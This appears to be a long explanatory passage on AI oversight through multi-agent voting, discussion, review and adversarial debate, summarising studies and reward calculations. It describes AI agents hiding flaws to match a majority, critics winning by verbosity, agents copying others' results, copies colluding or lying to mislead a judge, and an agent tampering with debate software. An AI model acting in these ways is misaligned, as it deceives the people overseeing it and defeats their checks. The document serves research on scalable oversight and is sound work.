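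These figures treat human judgement as the standard. Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026) points out that the main measure of missed weaknesses gives the models no credit for problems that only they noticed. The same article describes an experiment in which nine models acted as area chairs. All nine disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of submissions when they read AI reviews, and on 5.8% when they read human reviews. Part of this difference is unsurprising, because the conferences had based their decisions on those human reviews.

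A single AI review may well be better than a single human one. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared reviews by well-paid experts with AI reviews of the same papers. According to Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’*, three former journal editors assessed ten randomly selected pairs and preferred the AI review 87% of the time. This is compatible with Wei and colleagues' results, because a weaker reviewer who notices something new can add much more than a second excellent review that repeats the first.

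Models that share blind spots can still give very different scores. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), six models rated 150 papers. Four rated 80 to 99% of the papers "weak accept" or higher, while the other two did so for only 7 to 17%. The models also ranked the papers quite differently, with correlations between 0.15 and 0.66. The result of a majority vote among these models would depend heavily on how many lenient ones the panel included, and their disagreement would not reveal which weaknesses they had all missed.

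Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including more varied models, prompts that highlighted missed weaknesses, and measures to discourage conformity. None both restored independent judgement and improved the panel's scores. They did not test a reviewer whose reward depended on exposing a flaw, so the study cannot show whether one would have found what the panel missed. The human reviewers had no such reward either, and their wider coverage is good evidence that real variety helps without opposition. In peer review, a paper's authors have a clear stake in the verdict and can argue against each criticism in the rebuttal, but they have no reason to point out a weakness that every reviewer overlooked.

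## Discussion among agents that share a goal

Panel members who vote separately have no way to tell one another about the words "per lane". Cooperative discussion gives them one. Most versions follow the protocol that Du and colleagues introduced in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023):

1. Several agents, usually copies of one model, answer a question independently.
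2. Each agent receives its own answer and those of the others, with an instruction to revise its answer.
3. All the agents revise at once, and the exchange repeats for a fixed number of rounds.
4. The most common final answer becomes the group's answer.

A typical prompt, from *Debate or Vote*, tells each agent to use the other opinions "carefully as additional advice". Unlike samples in a vote, these agents see each other's conclusions and could attack them, but no agent gains when another's answer turns out to be wrong. Often the agents have no training for discussion.

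### Separating the vote from the discussion

A discussion that ends in a vote combines two methods, and either could explain an improvement over a single agent. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li measured them separately by scoring a vote among five agents with no discussion, then votes taken after two, three and five rounds of discussion. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and test | Single agent | Vote only | 2 rounds | 3 rounds | 5 rounds |
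|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, average of seven tests | 72.1 | 76.9 | 73.8 | 71.1 | 70.5 |
| Llama3.1-8B, average of seven tests | 62.0 | 72.4 | 69.3 | 67.9 | 67.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, arithmetic | 81.4 | 99.0 | 76.0 | 67.0 | 67.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, everyday reasoning | 81.5 | 83.0 | 85.7 | 85.0 | 84.3 |

On average, both models did best with a vote and no discussion. The difference was clearest on the arithmetic test, where Qwen's errors were scattered, so the vote removed nearly all of them, while discussion brought many back. If the agents had only come to agree with one another, each as accurate as before, the score would have been about 81%. It fell to 67%, so discussion did some harm beyond making the agents agree.

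For Qwen, however, the arithmetic test accounts for the whole gap between the vote and two rounds of discussion. On the other six tests, two rounds averaged 73.4% and the vote 73.2%. On the everyday reasoning questions, discussion produced eight more correct answers out of 300 than the vote. For Llama, the vote stayed about 2.5 points ahead even without the arithmetic test. On grade-school mathematics, the larger Qwen2.5-32B scored 75.7% when answering alone, 94.3% with a vote and 94.0% after two rounds. Voting therefore produced most of the improvement, which discussion sometimes increased slightly and sometimes reduced considerably.

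### Why discussion can leave accuracy unchanged

Choi and colleagues explain these results with a simple model, in which each agent holds a weight for every possible answer. If the weights sum to A and the right answer has weight a, the agent answers correctly with probability p = a/A. Their proof then takes four steps:

1. Each agent picks an answer at random, in proportion to its weights.
2. An agent sees n answers, including its own, and adds 1 to an answer's weight each time that answer appears. If c of the n answers are right, its new probability of being right is (a + c)/(A + n).
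3. Suppose that the agents it hears from are right with probability p on average, as identical agents that all see one another are. The expected value of c is then np.
4. Since a = pA, the expected new probability is (pA + np)/(A + n) = p.

Suppose an agent puts a weight of 6 out of 10 on the right answer and then sees five answers. If three are right, its probability of being right stays at 0.6 (9/15). If all five are right, it rises to 0.73, and if only one is right, it falls to 0.47. Averaged over all possible outcomes, these changes cancel. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale. In the experiments, the average accuracy of individual agents also stayed roughly flat from round to round.

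The result depends on how agents in the model influence one another. The agents count answers without examining them, so a wrong answer influences them as much as a right one with the same support.

Discussion can make a group's majority vote less accurate even if each member stays as accurate as before. Five independent agents that are each right 60% of the time produce a correct majority 68% of the time. If discussion makes them unanimous and leaves each one right 60% of the time, the majority is right only 60% of the time, no better than a single agent, because their errors are no longer independent.

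To find out what would help, Choi and colleagues changed the rules so that agents never revised a correct answer. Qwen's average accuracy after five rounds rose from about 71% to 83%, but this rule requires the answer key. They also tested a rule that doesn't, in which agents kept any answer that matched the previous round's majority. Average accuracy was then about 75%, still slightly below the vote without discussion, so the rule mainly kept discussion from overturning the majority's answer.

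### When one right answer can spread

Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, reach the opposite conclusion. In their theory, an agent's answer depends on how it interprets the task, and other agents' responses are evidence about which interpretation is right. After reading responses z₁ to zₙ to a task x, an agent gives interpretation θ a weight proportional to

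P(θ) · P(x | θ) · P(z₁ | θ) · … · P(zₙ | θ)

The first factor is how plausible the interpretation was beforehand, the second is how well it fits the task, and the rest are how well it explains each response. The theory makes five main assumptions:

- The right interpretation leads to correct answers more often than any other.
- The task fits the right interpretation better than any other.
- No agent rules out any interpretation completely.
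- Once the interpretation is fixed, the agents' responses are independent.
- At least one initial response fits the right interpretation better than any other.

Under these assumptions, Hu and colleagues prove that the discussion's final answer is more likely to be correct than the initial majority vote.

In the bridge example, 40 tonnes could be the load per lane or the load on the whole bridge. Suppose an agent initially finds these two interpretations equally plausible. One response quotes the words "per lane", which is 20 times as likely under the right interpretation. Four others are "safe", each of which is twice as likely under the wrong one. The odds in favour of the right interpretation become 20/2⁴, or 1.25 to 1, so one good response outweighs four bad ones. If each bad response is instead three times as likely under the wrong interpretation, the odds fall to 20/3⁴, or about 1 to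 4. The good response still improves the odds, but the agent now favours the wrong interpretation.

Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* that the theories are compatible, because Choi and colleagues describe a neutral regime and Hu and colleagues a corrective one, which a correct initial response can bring about. But a correct response is often present in Choi and colleagues' model too, where it changes nothing on average. The deeper difference is that Hu and colleagues give a correct response more weight than a wrong one and assume that the task favours the right interpretation. The second assumption fails for systematic errors. If the layout of the load table makes the wrong interpretation seem more natural to every agent, the task favours that interpretation instead.

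Research on people suggests that a correct answer carries more weight when others can check it. *Social Reasoning in Machines*, a master's thesis (Pecher, 2026), cites studies of the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle that about 90% of people fail alone. Small groups solve it 70 to 80% of the time, provided at least one member has the right insight. Once someone explains the solution, the others can verify it themselves. If an agent quotes the words "per lane", the other agents could check its answer in the same way.

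Results with language models are mixed. Hu and colleagues report that discussion brought significant improvements over majority voting when models judged answers. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small models as judges of whether answers were correct and found that no discussion outperformed its strongest member, although this result may be specific to the paper's protocol. Yoa and colleagues compared a vote among seven samples with a discussion among three agents. On MATH-500, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 80.0% alone, 86.4% with the vote and 74.8% with the discussion. On the hardest problems of a related test, GPT-4.1 mini scored 79.8% alone, 84.7% with the vote and 86.4% with the discussion.

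Their own method has one leading agent consult others only when its token probabilities suggest that it is unsure. It scored 87.2% and 86.6% on these tests, using about a tenth as many tokens as full discussion. But in their calibration data, even the most confident answers were wrong 14.5% of the time, and the method will tend to leave such errors unchecked.

### Varied starting answers and stated confidence

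Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, use the model of Choi and colleagues but look for ways to avoid its conclusion. They first make the starting answers more varied by drawing ten samples and choosing five that differ from one another as much as possible. For Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the share of questions with at least one correct starting answer from 79% to 91%. Choosing varied answers does not change how the agents influence one another afterwards, and it helps only if discussions that start with more distinct answers are at least as likely to succeed as those that start with fewer.

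They also have agents state their confidence from 0 to 10 and give confident answers more weight. If confident answers are more often right, expected accuracy rises with each round. In the earlier example, suppose three right answers count 1.2 each and two wrong ones 0.7 each. The agent's probability of being right becomes (6 + 3.6)/15, or 0.64, instead of staying at 0.6.

Language models tend to be overconfident, so Zhu and colleagues trained them using known answers. The training rewarded correct answers, high confidence in right answers and low confidence in wrong ones. A control version had the same varied start and training to choose the best answer, but no reward for accurate confidence. The table gives Qwen2.5-7B's percentage of correct answers.

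| Test | Vote | Ordinary discussion | Varied start, trained without confidence | Varied start, trained with confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 90.8 | 84.7 | 89.3 | 93.2 |
| MMLU | 76.4 | 72.7 | 75.2 | 76.9 |
| GPQA | 33.5 | 33.9 | 35.3 | 36.1 |

The full method outperformed the vote on all three tests, though only slightly on MMLU. The control suggests that confidence helped Qwen, but it made no real difference for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K (89.0% versus 89.1%). The comparison with the vote is also uneven, because the vote used an untrained model.

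Ordinary variety among starting answers was only very weakly correlated with the benefit of discussion (0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama). It explained less than 1% of the differences in that benefit between questions.

*Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) avoids the neutral result in a similar way, by training agents to lean toward the correct answer when they privately assess a discussion. Both methods use known answers during training, and neither rewards an agent for defeating another. Opposition is therefore not the only way to make discussion improve accuracy, at least where developers have suitable problems with known answers.

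### Disagreement that agents withhold or abandon

An agent with the right answer can influence the others only by stating it. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, model an agent whose private answer differs from the majority it sees. With probability c, the agent states the majority's answer instead of its own, and then adopts that answer privately with probability a. If it states its own answer, the visible disagreement leads agents to reconsider, which turns wrong answers into right ones at a net rate γ.

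When only a small minority is right, its size changes in each round by a factor of

1 − c·a + (1 − c)·γ

The minority grows if this factor is greater than 1, which requires c to be less than γ/(γ + a). If a is 0.5 and γ is 0.6, the threshold is about 0.55. With these values, the correct minority grows by 38% in a round if agents withhold 20% of their disagreements and shrinks by 28% if they withhold 80%.

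Mansuri and colleagues tested nine language models on tasks in which each agent holds private clues, and only the combined clues reveal the answer. Discussion has an advantage over voting on such tasks because it lets agents share their clues. The researchers queried each agent separately for its private answer and told it that nobody would see the reply. As the model predicts, discussion helped less the further withholding rose above the threshold. Telling agents to answer honestly reduced withholding, and telling them to value cohesion increased it.

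Making agents speak up is not always enough. In a follow-up with four models, preventing all withholding improved the results only for GPT-4o mini. The other three, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, already gave the same answers in public and in private. Models that reason before answering often stated their disagreement but then adopted the majority's answer. Switching reasoning off made discussion more useful. The reasoning models also tended to share clues that supported their own answer and hold back clues against it.

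Discussion also removes information that a later check could have used. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), a study of code correctness, states in its subtitle that one round of discussion "erases the disagreement that verification needs". A developer can guard against this by saving the independent answers before the agents read one another's.

### Grok 4.20 and the missing information about rewards

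Commercial products use this kind of design too. Press accounts describe the agents in Grok 4.20's multi-agent model as arguing with one another. xAI's documentation, *Multi Agent*, says they "discuss and collaborate" on a query. Users can choose four or 16 agents, which specialize in tasks such as searching the web or analyzing data. A leader agent combines their findings and writes the answer.

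On this description, the product is a cooperative discussion with a leader in place of the final vote. The documentation does not explain how xAI trained or rewarded the agents, so readers cannot tell from it whether any agent gains when another's conclusion fails. Users cannot learn much by watching the agents either, because by default they receive only the leader's answer and its tool calls. If one agent found the words "per lane" and the leader disregarded the finding, the user would normally not know.

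### Assigned devil's advocates

The simplest way to introduce disagreement into a group is to assign someone to disagree. This devil's advocate argues against the prevailing view whether or not they share the objection. In experiments published in 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared devil's advocates with authentic dissenters, who held the minority view they argued for. People who faced an authentic dissenter produced more and better solutions than people who faced a devil's advocate.

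*Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) gives a possible reason. People can struggle to argue points they do not believe, and their counterarguments may be superficial or unpersuasive. The paper suggests giving the role of devil's advocate to an AI system, and cites a risk-prediction experiment in which this could improve a group's decisions under the right conditions.

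Social awkwardness doesn't hold back a language model playing devil's advocate, but its instructions can still weaken its criticism. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) includes a prompt for a devil's advocate in a group choosing a supplier. The prompt tells the model to first express agreement with the others, and then to "gently" offer an opinion or ask a question. This may be sensible in a group of people who could ignore a blunt critic, but it would be a poor way to check whether a bridge can carry its load.

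A stronger prompt would still not change the model's reward, and habits rewarded in training can override an assigned role. In Qian's committees, for example, the hostile instructions changed the tone of the replies far more than the options the members finally chose.

### Reviews that change analyses without settling them

Agents can also criticize one another's work in writing, which calls for more than comparing answers. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had 150 Claude agents independently test six hypotheses about the market for a large US stock fund, using ten years of trading data. Each agent then revised its analysis after AI agents reviewed it in writing, and again after seeing the five top-rated reports. The agents worked in isolation because some had found and copied others' results in trial runs without isolation.

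After the reviews, 42% of the agents changed the measure they used, but the spread of their estimates stayed almost the same. Across the six hypotheses, 28% of estimates moved toward the median and 36% moved away from it.

Seeing the top-rated reports had a much stronger effect, reducing the spread by 80 to 99% among agents that converged on the same type of measure. But the way agents changed their measures suggests imitation. When estimating the trend in trading volume, 87% of agents that had measured it in dollars switched to counting shares, while 68% of those that had counted shares switched to dollars. Gao and Xiao call the result "agreement on whom to copy rather than on what is correct".

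This experiment shows that neither revision nor convergence is good evidence that anyone has found an error. It cannot show that the reviews failed to find the truth, because many of the choices had no single right answer. For example, volume rose by about 6% a year when measured in dollars and fell by about 5% a year when measured in shares, and both measures are defensible.

Gao and Xiao then built a different system to check ten published studies. One agent listed the defensible ways to analyze the data, another removed the invalid ones, and a third wrote the code. A separate reviewer compared the code with the approved list and the raw data, and could stop the process until the coder fixed a serious fault. The reviewer found five such faults across the studies and about 40 other major ones. In one case, an agent had labelled an invalid procedure as a randomization test, and the reviewer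 caught the error before any person did. The procedure would have produced plausible numbers. The system never rewarded the reviewer for rejecting work, but the reviewer had a clear standard to check against and its objections had consequences, both of which were missing from the first round of reviews.

### Reviewers and a safety lead

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested fault-finding roles more directly. In one task, agents built a program to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both on the test data, so the agents had to choose a balance between them. The safety score was the share of cases caught.

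The team had eight coders and a project manager, which divided the work into eight parts. All ran on the same Claude model and shared a goal. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's safety score was 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's. With Opus 4.7 the gap was 36 points, and with two less capable models it was 5 points or less.

The researchers then tried several kinds of review, in which a coder could not finish its part until a reviewer approved it. The reviewer was a dedicated agent, another coder or the project manager. The researchers told some reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system, test the work and request changes if they had any concern. None of these arrangements reliably closed the gap.

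The table shows how far other changes raised the safety score above that of the original team, after allowing for differences between models.

| Change | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 |
| Group chat | 12.5 (not statistically significant) |
| Safety document shared with every coder | 15.2 |
| One coder named as safety lead | 26.4 |
| Safety lead and safety document | 31.8 |

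The safety lead was responsible for the finished system and could change any file. Using both the lead and the document worked most reliably, while the lead alone gave uneven results with two of the five models. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably work.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to run the assembled program on real data, to discover that it missed patients, or to fix the problem once they found it. Adjusting for these three behaviours reduced the difference between a single agent and a team from 24.1 points to 3.9. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the lead and document together were again the most reliable change, but diffusion of responsibility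 explained the gap less clearly.

The safety lead was an ordinary team member with a different assignment, and it gained nothing from showing that a colleague was wrong. Its success is good evidence that some failures of cooperative teams can be fixed without opposition. If nobody is checking the whole system, assigning one agent to check it and giving that agent the authority to make repairs can be enough. The reviewers' poor results show that telling agents to find faults is not enough. The study doesn't establish why, but one likely reason is that the reviewers judged one coder's submission at a time and had to ask someone else to make the changes.

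Srinivasan and colleagues did not test an agent that earned reward when others accepted its objections, so their results do not show whether such an agent would have done better than the lead. They were also trying to match the behaviour of a single agent, which already handled these tasks more safely than the group did. A lead can restore checks that the model would have made working alone. In the bridge example, it might compare the load with the strength of the beams after every coder had left that check to someone else. But the lead is a copy of the same model, so if the layout of the table misleads that model every time, the lead will also use 40 tonnes instead of 80.

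## What makes one component the opponent of another

An opponent gains from finding a fault. The safety lead in the experiments of Srinivasan and colleagues could change the program, but it gained nothing from finding the program unsafe. In the debate game of Irving and colleagues, by contrast, two agents each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number. A human judge picks the winner, for instance the agent that said the most useful true thing. The reward is constant-sum, so whatever one agent gains the other loses.

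In the bridge example, a proposer answers "safe" and an opponent answers "unsafe". The proposer argues that the beams can carry 60 tonnes and the load is 40. The opponent replies that 40 tonnes is the load per lane, and the bridge has two lanes. A judge who could not design a bridge can still open the table and read the words "per lane". The proposer can then give any good reply it has, such as a rule that only one lane may be open at a time, and the judge can check that too.

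The agents choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so the game does not force either to defend a falsehood. The debate is needed only in training. Afterwards, developers can take an agent's answer directly, hoping it has learned to give answers that would survive an attack. This depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues say experiments must test for each setting.

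### How a short debate can settle a long question

A debate follows a single line of argument, even if the full case for an answer has millions of parts. Suppose the question is how many primes there are up to about a million, and the judge has time to test only one number. The proposer states a total and splits it into counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of the two counts is wrong, and the opponent names a wrong one. The proposer then splits that count in the same way. After 20 rounds, only one number is left, and the judge tests it.

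Irving and colleagues describe the power of debate using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. A judge limited to quick checks can confirm a single agent's answer to any problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. With a debate between perfect players, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE is thought to be much larger than NP.

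A novice who cannot evaluate a single move in Go can still count the score after two experts finish playing. Kovařík and Carey (2019) point out in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* that such a game is already a debate about who wins, but that few problems take this form by default.

### Five conditions for useful opposition

Removing one feature of the bridge debate at a time shows what the opponent needs:

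1. It sees the conclusion. Otherwise it can only give its own estimate of the load, like a member of an ensemble.
2. It gains if the judge rejects the conclusion. Otherwise agreeing may pay as well as searching the file.
3. It is able to find the fault. A reward does not help an opponent that cannot read the table.
4. The judge checks its claims. A judge who simply trusts the more confident agent gives both of them a reason to sound confident.
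5. Its success changes the outcome. If the engineer builds the bridge anyway, or the proposer earns the same reward as before, the objection has achieved nothing.

A component is the opponent of another if it gains when the other's conclusion is rejected. The other four conditions determine whether its opposition is useful, and an independent check needs them too.

An experiment by Irving and colleagues shows why the conclusion should be fixed before the attack begins. Two players saw an image of a handwritten digit and took turns revealing a total of six pixels to a judge, a small neural network that could not see the rest. One player was honest, and the other tried to make the judge choose a wrong digit. The honest player won on 88.9% of the images when the dishonest player had to name its digit in advance, but on only 74.4% when the dishonest player could win with any wrong digit.

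Elasky and colleagues provide evidence on whether the opponent's ability and the judge's checking matter, although their critic was free to agree with the answer. They tested five pairs of a strong model and a weaker judge on programming and logic problems. The critic helped in the three pairs where it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong and the judge checked what it said. In the other two pairs, the judges checked less after the critic responded, and summarized its objections as if they were testimony. Five pairs are too few to separate the effects of the critic's accuracy and the judge's checking from each other or from the models' general ability.

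Gao and Xiao's two kinds of review illustrate the last condition, because only the reviewer with the power to stop the process could force a correction.

### What a reviewer earns by searching

A small calculation shows how the reward affects a reviewer's behaviour. Suppose 20% of designs contain a flaw, and a careful search finds an existing flaw 70% of the time. The search costs 0.05, which might represent computing time. The reviewer earns 1 for each objection that the judge upholds, and for now the judge upholds every sound objection and no others. On average, searching earns

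0.2 × 0.7 × 1 − 0.05 = 0.14 − 0.05 = 0.09

Approving without a search earns nothing, so training favours searching.

Now suppose the reviewer earns 1 for matching the majority of a panel that approves every design without examining it. Approving without searching for flaws earns 1. Searching and then approving regardless earns 0.95, and searching and reporting the flaws earns 0.86 − 0.05 = 0.81. The reviewer therefore earns the most by not searching, and if it does find a flaw, it earns more by not reporting it.

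Rewarding accuracy would work as well as opposition in this example. A reviewer that earns 1 for each correct verdict gets 0.80 by approving everything and 0.94 − 0.05 = 0.89 by searching, again a gain of 0.09. But to reward accuracy, developers have to know which designs are sound, whereas to reward an opponent they need only a judge who can tell whether a particular objection is valid. For example, the engineer with the bridge can look for the words "per lane" without knowing the right answer.

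Real judges also make mistakes. If the judge upholds 10% of invented objections and the reviewer isn't penalized for inventing them, a reviewer that objects to every design without looking earns 0.10, more than the 0.09 it would earn by searching honestly. It can earn even more by searching first and inventing an objection only when it finds nothing. The table compares these strategies with and without a penalty of 0.2 for each objection the judge rejects.

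| What the reviewer does | No penalty | Penalty of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Approves everything without looking | 0 | 0 |
| Searches and reports only real flaws | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Invents an objection every time | 0.10 | −0.08 |
| Searches, and invents an objection if it finds nothing | 0.18 | 0.02 |

With the penalty, honest searching becomes the best strategy. Any penalty above 1/9 makes inventing objections a losing strategy. But a penalty cannot make up for a poor judge, because it also applies to sound objections that the judge fails to understand. If the judge upheld only a third of sound objections, searching would not be worth the effort even without a penalty.

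A constant-sum reward alone does not discourage false alarms, since an opponent that loses with an invented objection does no worse than one that concedes. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) report in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that an early version of their critic won on almost all problems by writing at length, which the judge favoured, until they limited the number of words.

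Successful opposition can also remove the reason to search for flaws, by making them rare. In the example, honest searching is worthwhile only while more than about 7% of designs are flawed (0.05/0.7). Irving and colleagues describe a cycle that could follow, in which both agents become honest and forget how to point out lies, and then one returns to lying and wins for a while. Training against a selection of earlier opponents sometimes prevents such cycles.

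### The economics of advocacy

Economists studied the same problem in courts and companies, where people with a stake in a decision supply the information for it. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked when competition between such parties brings out all the relevant facts. They assumed the decision-maker can verify whatever the parties report, so a party can mislead only by leaving something out.

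A shrewd decision-maker may not need competition. For example, an engineer who knows that every load file gives the number of lanes, and that the contractor wants approval, can assume the worst if the contractor's summary omits that number. A less informed engineer would miss the omission, and a second contractor who also wanted approval would leave out the same fact. But if the parties' interests are opposed enough, each has a reason to report what the other omits. The decision-maker then needs less prior knowledge and suspicion, and may need none.

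This is a good argument for opposed rewards instead of just more advisers, but it applies only as far as the judge can check what the agents say, because a language model can invent a fact as easily as it can omit one.

*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) argues that two advocates for opposite causes can have stronger incentives to look for evidence than one neutral investigator, when pay can depend only on the final decision. Suppose a town may raise a bridge's weight limit, lower it or leave it alone. One search is for evidence in favour of raising the limit and another is for evidence in favour of lowering it, and each succeeds with probability 0.7. If both succeed, the evidence cancels out and the limit stays the same.

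A single investigator who earns 1 for any change gets paid with probability 0.7 after one search. After both searches, the limit changes only if exactly one has succeeded, which has probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. The second search lowers the investigator's expected pay, so the town hears only one side. The town could instead hire two advocates and pay one if the limit rises and the other if it falls. If both search, each wins with probability 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. An advocate who does not search never wins, so both search if a search costs less than 0.21.

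The drawback is that an advocate who finds evidence for the other side has a reason to hide it, so the town depends on the other advocate to find it independently.

### One model can oppose itself

The number of models in a system and their instructions do not show whether it contains opposition. Kenton and colleagues trained a single Gemini model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticize the solutions. The two roles were opposed even though they shared every parameter. A judge voted eight times on each solution, and if six votes favoured the solver, the solver's output received a reward of 0.75 and the critic's received 0.25. Training made the model more likely to write solutions that survive criticism when it acted as solver, and criticism that defeats solutions when it acted as critic.

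The researchers also tried two sets of instructions for the critic. One told it to confirm correct solutions and object only to significant flaws, and the other told it to present the strongest evidence against the solution. In both cases the critic's reward was 1 minus the solver's, so the critic was an opponent even with neutral instructions. In *Theorist Toolbox*, by contrast, Codex had hostile instructions but gained nothing by breaking a result.

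Nine models from nine companies are not opponents if they are all rewarded for the right answer. Negative correlation learning does not create opposition either, because it rewards models for differing from the group rather than for showing that the group is wrong.

A generative adversarial network is a harder case because its two networks are opponents. The generator turns random numbers into pictures and is rewarded when the discriminator fails to tell them from real photographs. The discriminator is rewarded for telling them apart. However, they compete only over whether a picture looks real. The generator can succeed with a picture of a bridge that would collapse under traffic, as long as the picture resembles the photographs. The training program already has a record of which pictures are photographs, so the contest does not need a judge who can follow an argument.

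### Could copies collude?

If the proposer and opponent are copies of one model, they might learn to help each other instead of exposing each other's mistakes. A constant-sum reward gives them nothing to gain jointly, because if their rewards always add up to 1, the opponent gets less whenever the proposer gets more. Taking turns to win would earn each an average of 0.5, which equally strong opponents can expect anyway. An agreement to ignore errors would also be fragile, because the opponent could earn more by breaking it.

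Two opposing agents have a reason to collude once they share an interest. Developers could create a shared interest by accident if they rewarded both agents for appearing honest. Suppose each agent earns 0.8 when they agree, while an opponent that raises a sound objection has a 70% chance of earning 1 and otherwise earns 0. Objecting earns 0.7 on average, so the opponent does better by staying silent. Irving and colleagues warn that agents rewarded for appearing honest could tell consistent lies. They also consider a very capable agent that tampers with the debate software so that both sides always win.

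A shared interest can also come from outside the game. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) analyses agents that know the truth and gain mainly when a human chooses their answer, but also gain slightly when the human is wrong. The agents take turns choosing between two answers, and each sees the earlier choices. If they all agree, the human has to accept their answer. Otherwise they debate, and the answer with more supporters wins. The truth is slightly easier to support, so it wins a tie. The human then rewards one agent from the winning side, chosen at random.

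With two agents, both tell the truth. If the first agent lies, the second can tell the truth, win the tie and take the whole reward, whereas repeating the lie would earn it an expected half. The first agent therefore does better by telling the truth, and the second does the same because a lie would lose.

With three agents, there can be no tie. If the first two disagree, the third decides the majority and can expect half the reward either way, so it lies because it slightly prefers to mislead the human. The second agent can predict this and lies to avoid being the only one telling the truth, and the same reasoning leads the first to lie. Sornwanee proves that any even number of these agents will tell the truth and any odd number will lie. If the truth is slightly harder to support and the agents slightly prefer the human to be right, the pattern reverses.

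These results assume that every agent reasons perfectly about the others' choices, so they do not predict how current models would behave. But they show that competing to be chosen does not guarantee honesty, and that adding another debater can make the outcome worse.

### Blind spots that both sides share

A reward gives an opponent a reason to search but no new abilities. In the reviewer example, a search has to find at least a quarter of the flaws to offset the 0.05 subtracted for searching (0.05/0.2). If the opponent is a copy of the proposer and the load table misleads it nine times out of ten, searching for this kind of mistake yields an average of 0.2 × 0.1 − 0.05 = −0.03, so training would discourage it.

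If searching took less effort, the rare successes could help, because each time the opponent detected the words "per lane" and won, training would make it more likely to detect them again. But if it never detected them, there would be no success to reward. A different model, a calculator or a second source of data would be more useful than a change of reward.

The judge can miss errors too. Irving and colleagues discuss belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. A judge convinced that bridges of this type are safe might dismiss the objection about the lanes. Opposed rewards can make this worse, because an agent that has learned what the judge believes can win by repeating it.

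Irving and colleagues suggest choosing or training better judges, taking a majority vote among several, or using debate only for questions that people judge well. A vote among judges is a form of redundancy, so it corrects only mistakes that most of the judges do not make.

### Arguments too tangled to refute

An opponent may know that an argument is wrong and still be unable to show where the error is. *Debate update* (Barnes, 2020) describes tests with human debaters and judges in which a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

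*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with prime numbers. A quick test can show that a very large product of two primes isn't prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. A dishonest proposer claims that such a number is prime. It divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into ten ranges and claims that no range contains one.

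Exactly one of these ten claims is false, but neither side knows which. The opponent picks a range, the proposer divides it into ten smaller ones, and the process repeats. After six rounds, the chance that the opponent has picked the range containing the hidden factor every time is one in a million. If the opponent misses it even once, the judge ends up checking a true claim, and the lying proposer wins. The earlier debate about counting primes worked because the opponent could always tell which half of the count was wrong.

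Prover-estimator debate changes what the opponent has to do:

1. The prover states an answer, and the estimator gives a probability that the claim is true.
2. The prover says whether this probability is too high, too low or about right, and then breaks the claim into smaller claims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the smaller claims. If these imply a different probability for the original claim, the prover gains in proportion to the gap if it predicted the direction correctly, and loses in proportion if it predicted the wrong one.
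4. The prover chooses one of the smaller claims, and the process repeats from step 2 for that claim.
5. In the last round, human judgement takes the place of the estimator's new probabilities.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains from these comparisons. It only has to express the right amount of doubt, not locate the error. In the prime number example, it can give each of the ten claims a 90% probability of being true. Suppose the prover picks one and says this figure is too low. Nine times out of ten the claim is true and the prover gains 0.1, but one time in ten it is false and the prover loses 0.9. The average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, so the prover does not benefit from hiding the flaw.

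Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover while using a comparable amount of computation. An honest prover can also win if its argument is stable. An argument is stable to degree ρ if changing the answer to each smaller claim with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρε.

Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and we conclude that most studies support it. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn this conclusion, so ρ is 4. A proof that needs all ten of its steps has a ρ of 10, because a 10% chance of error in each step is enough to make the conclusion certain to fail if no two errors occur together.

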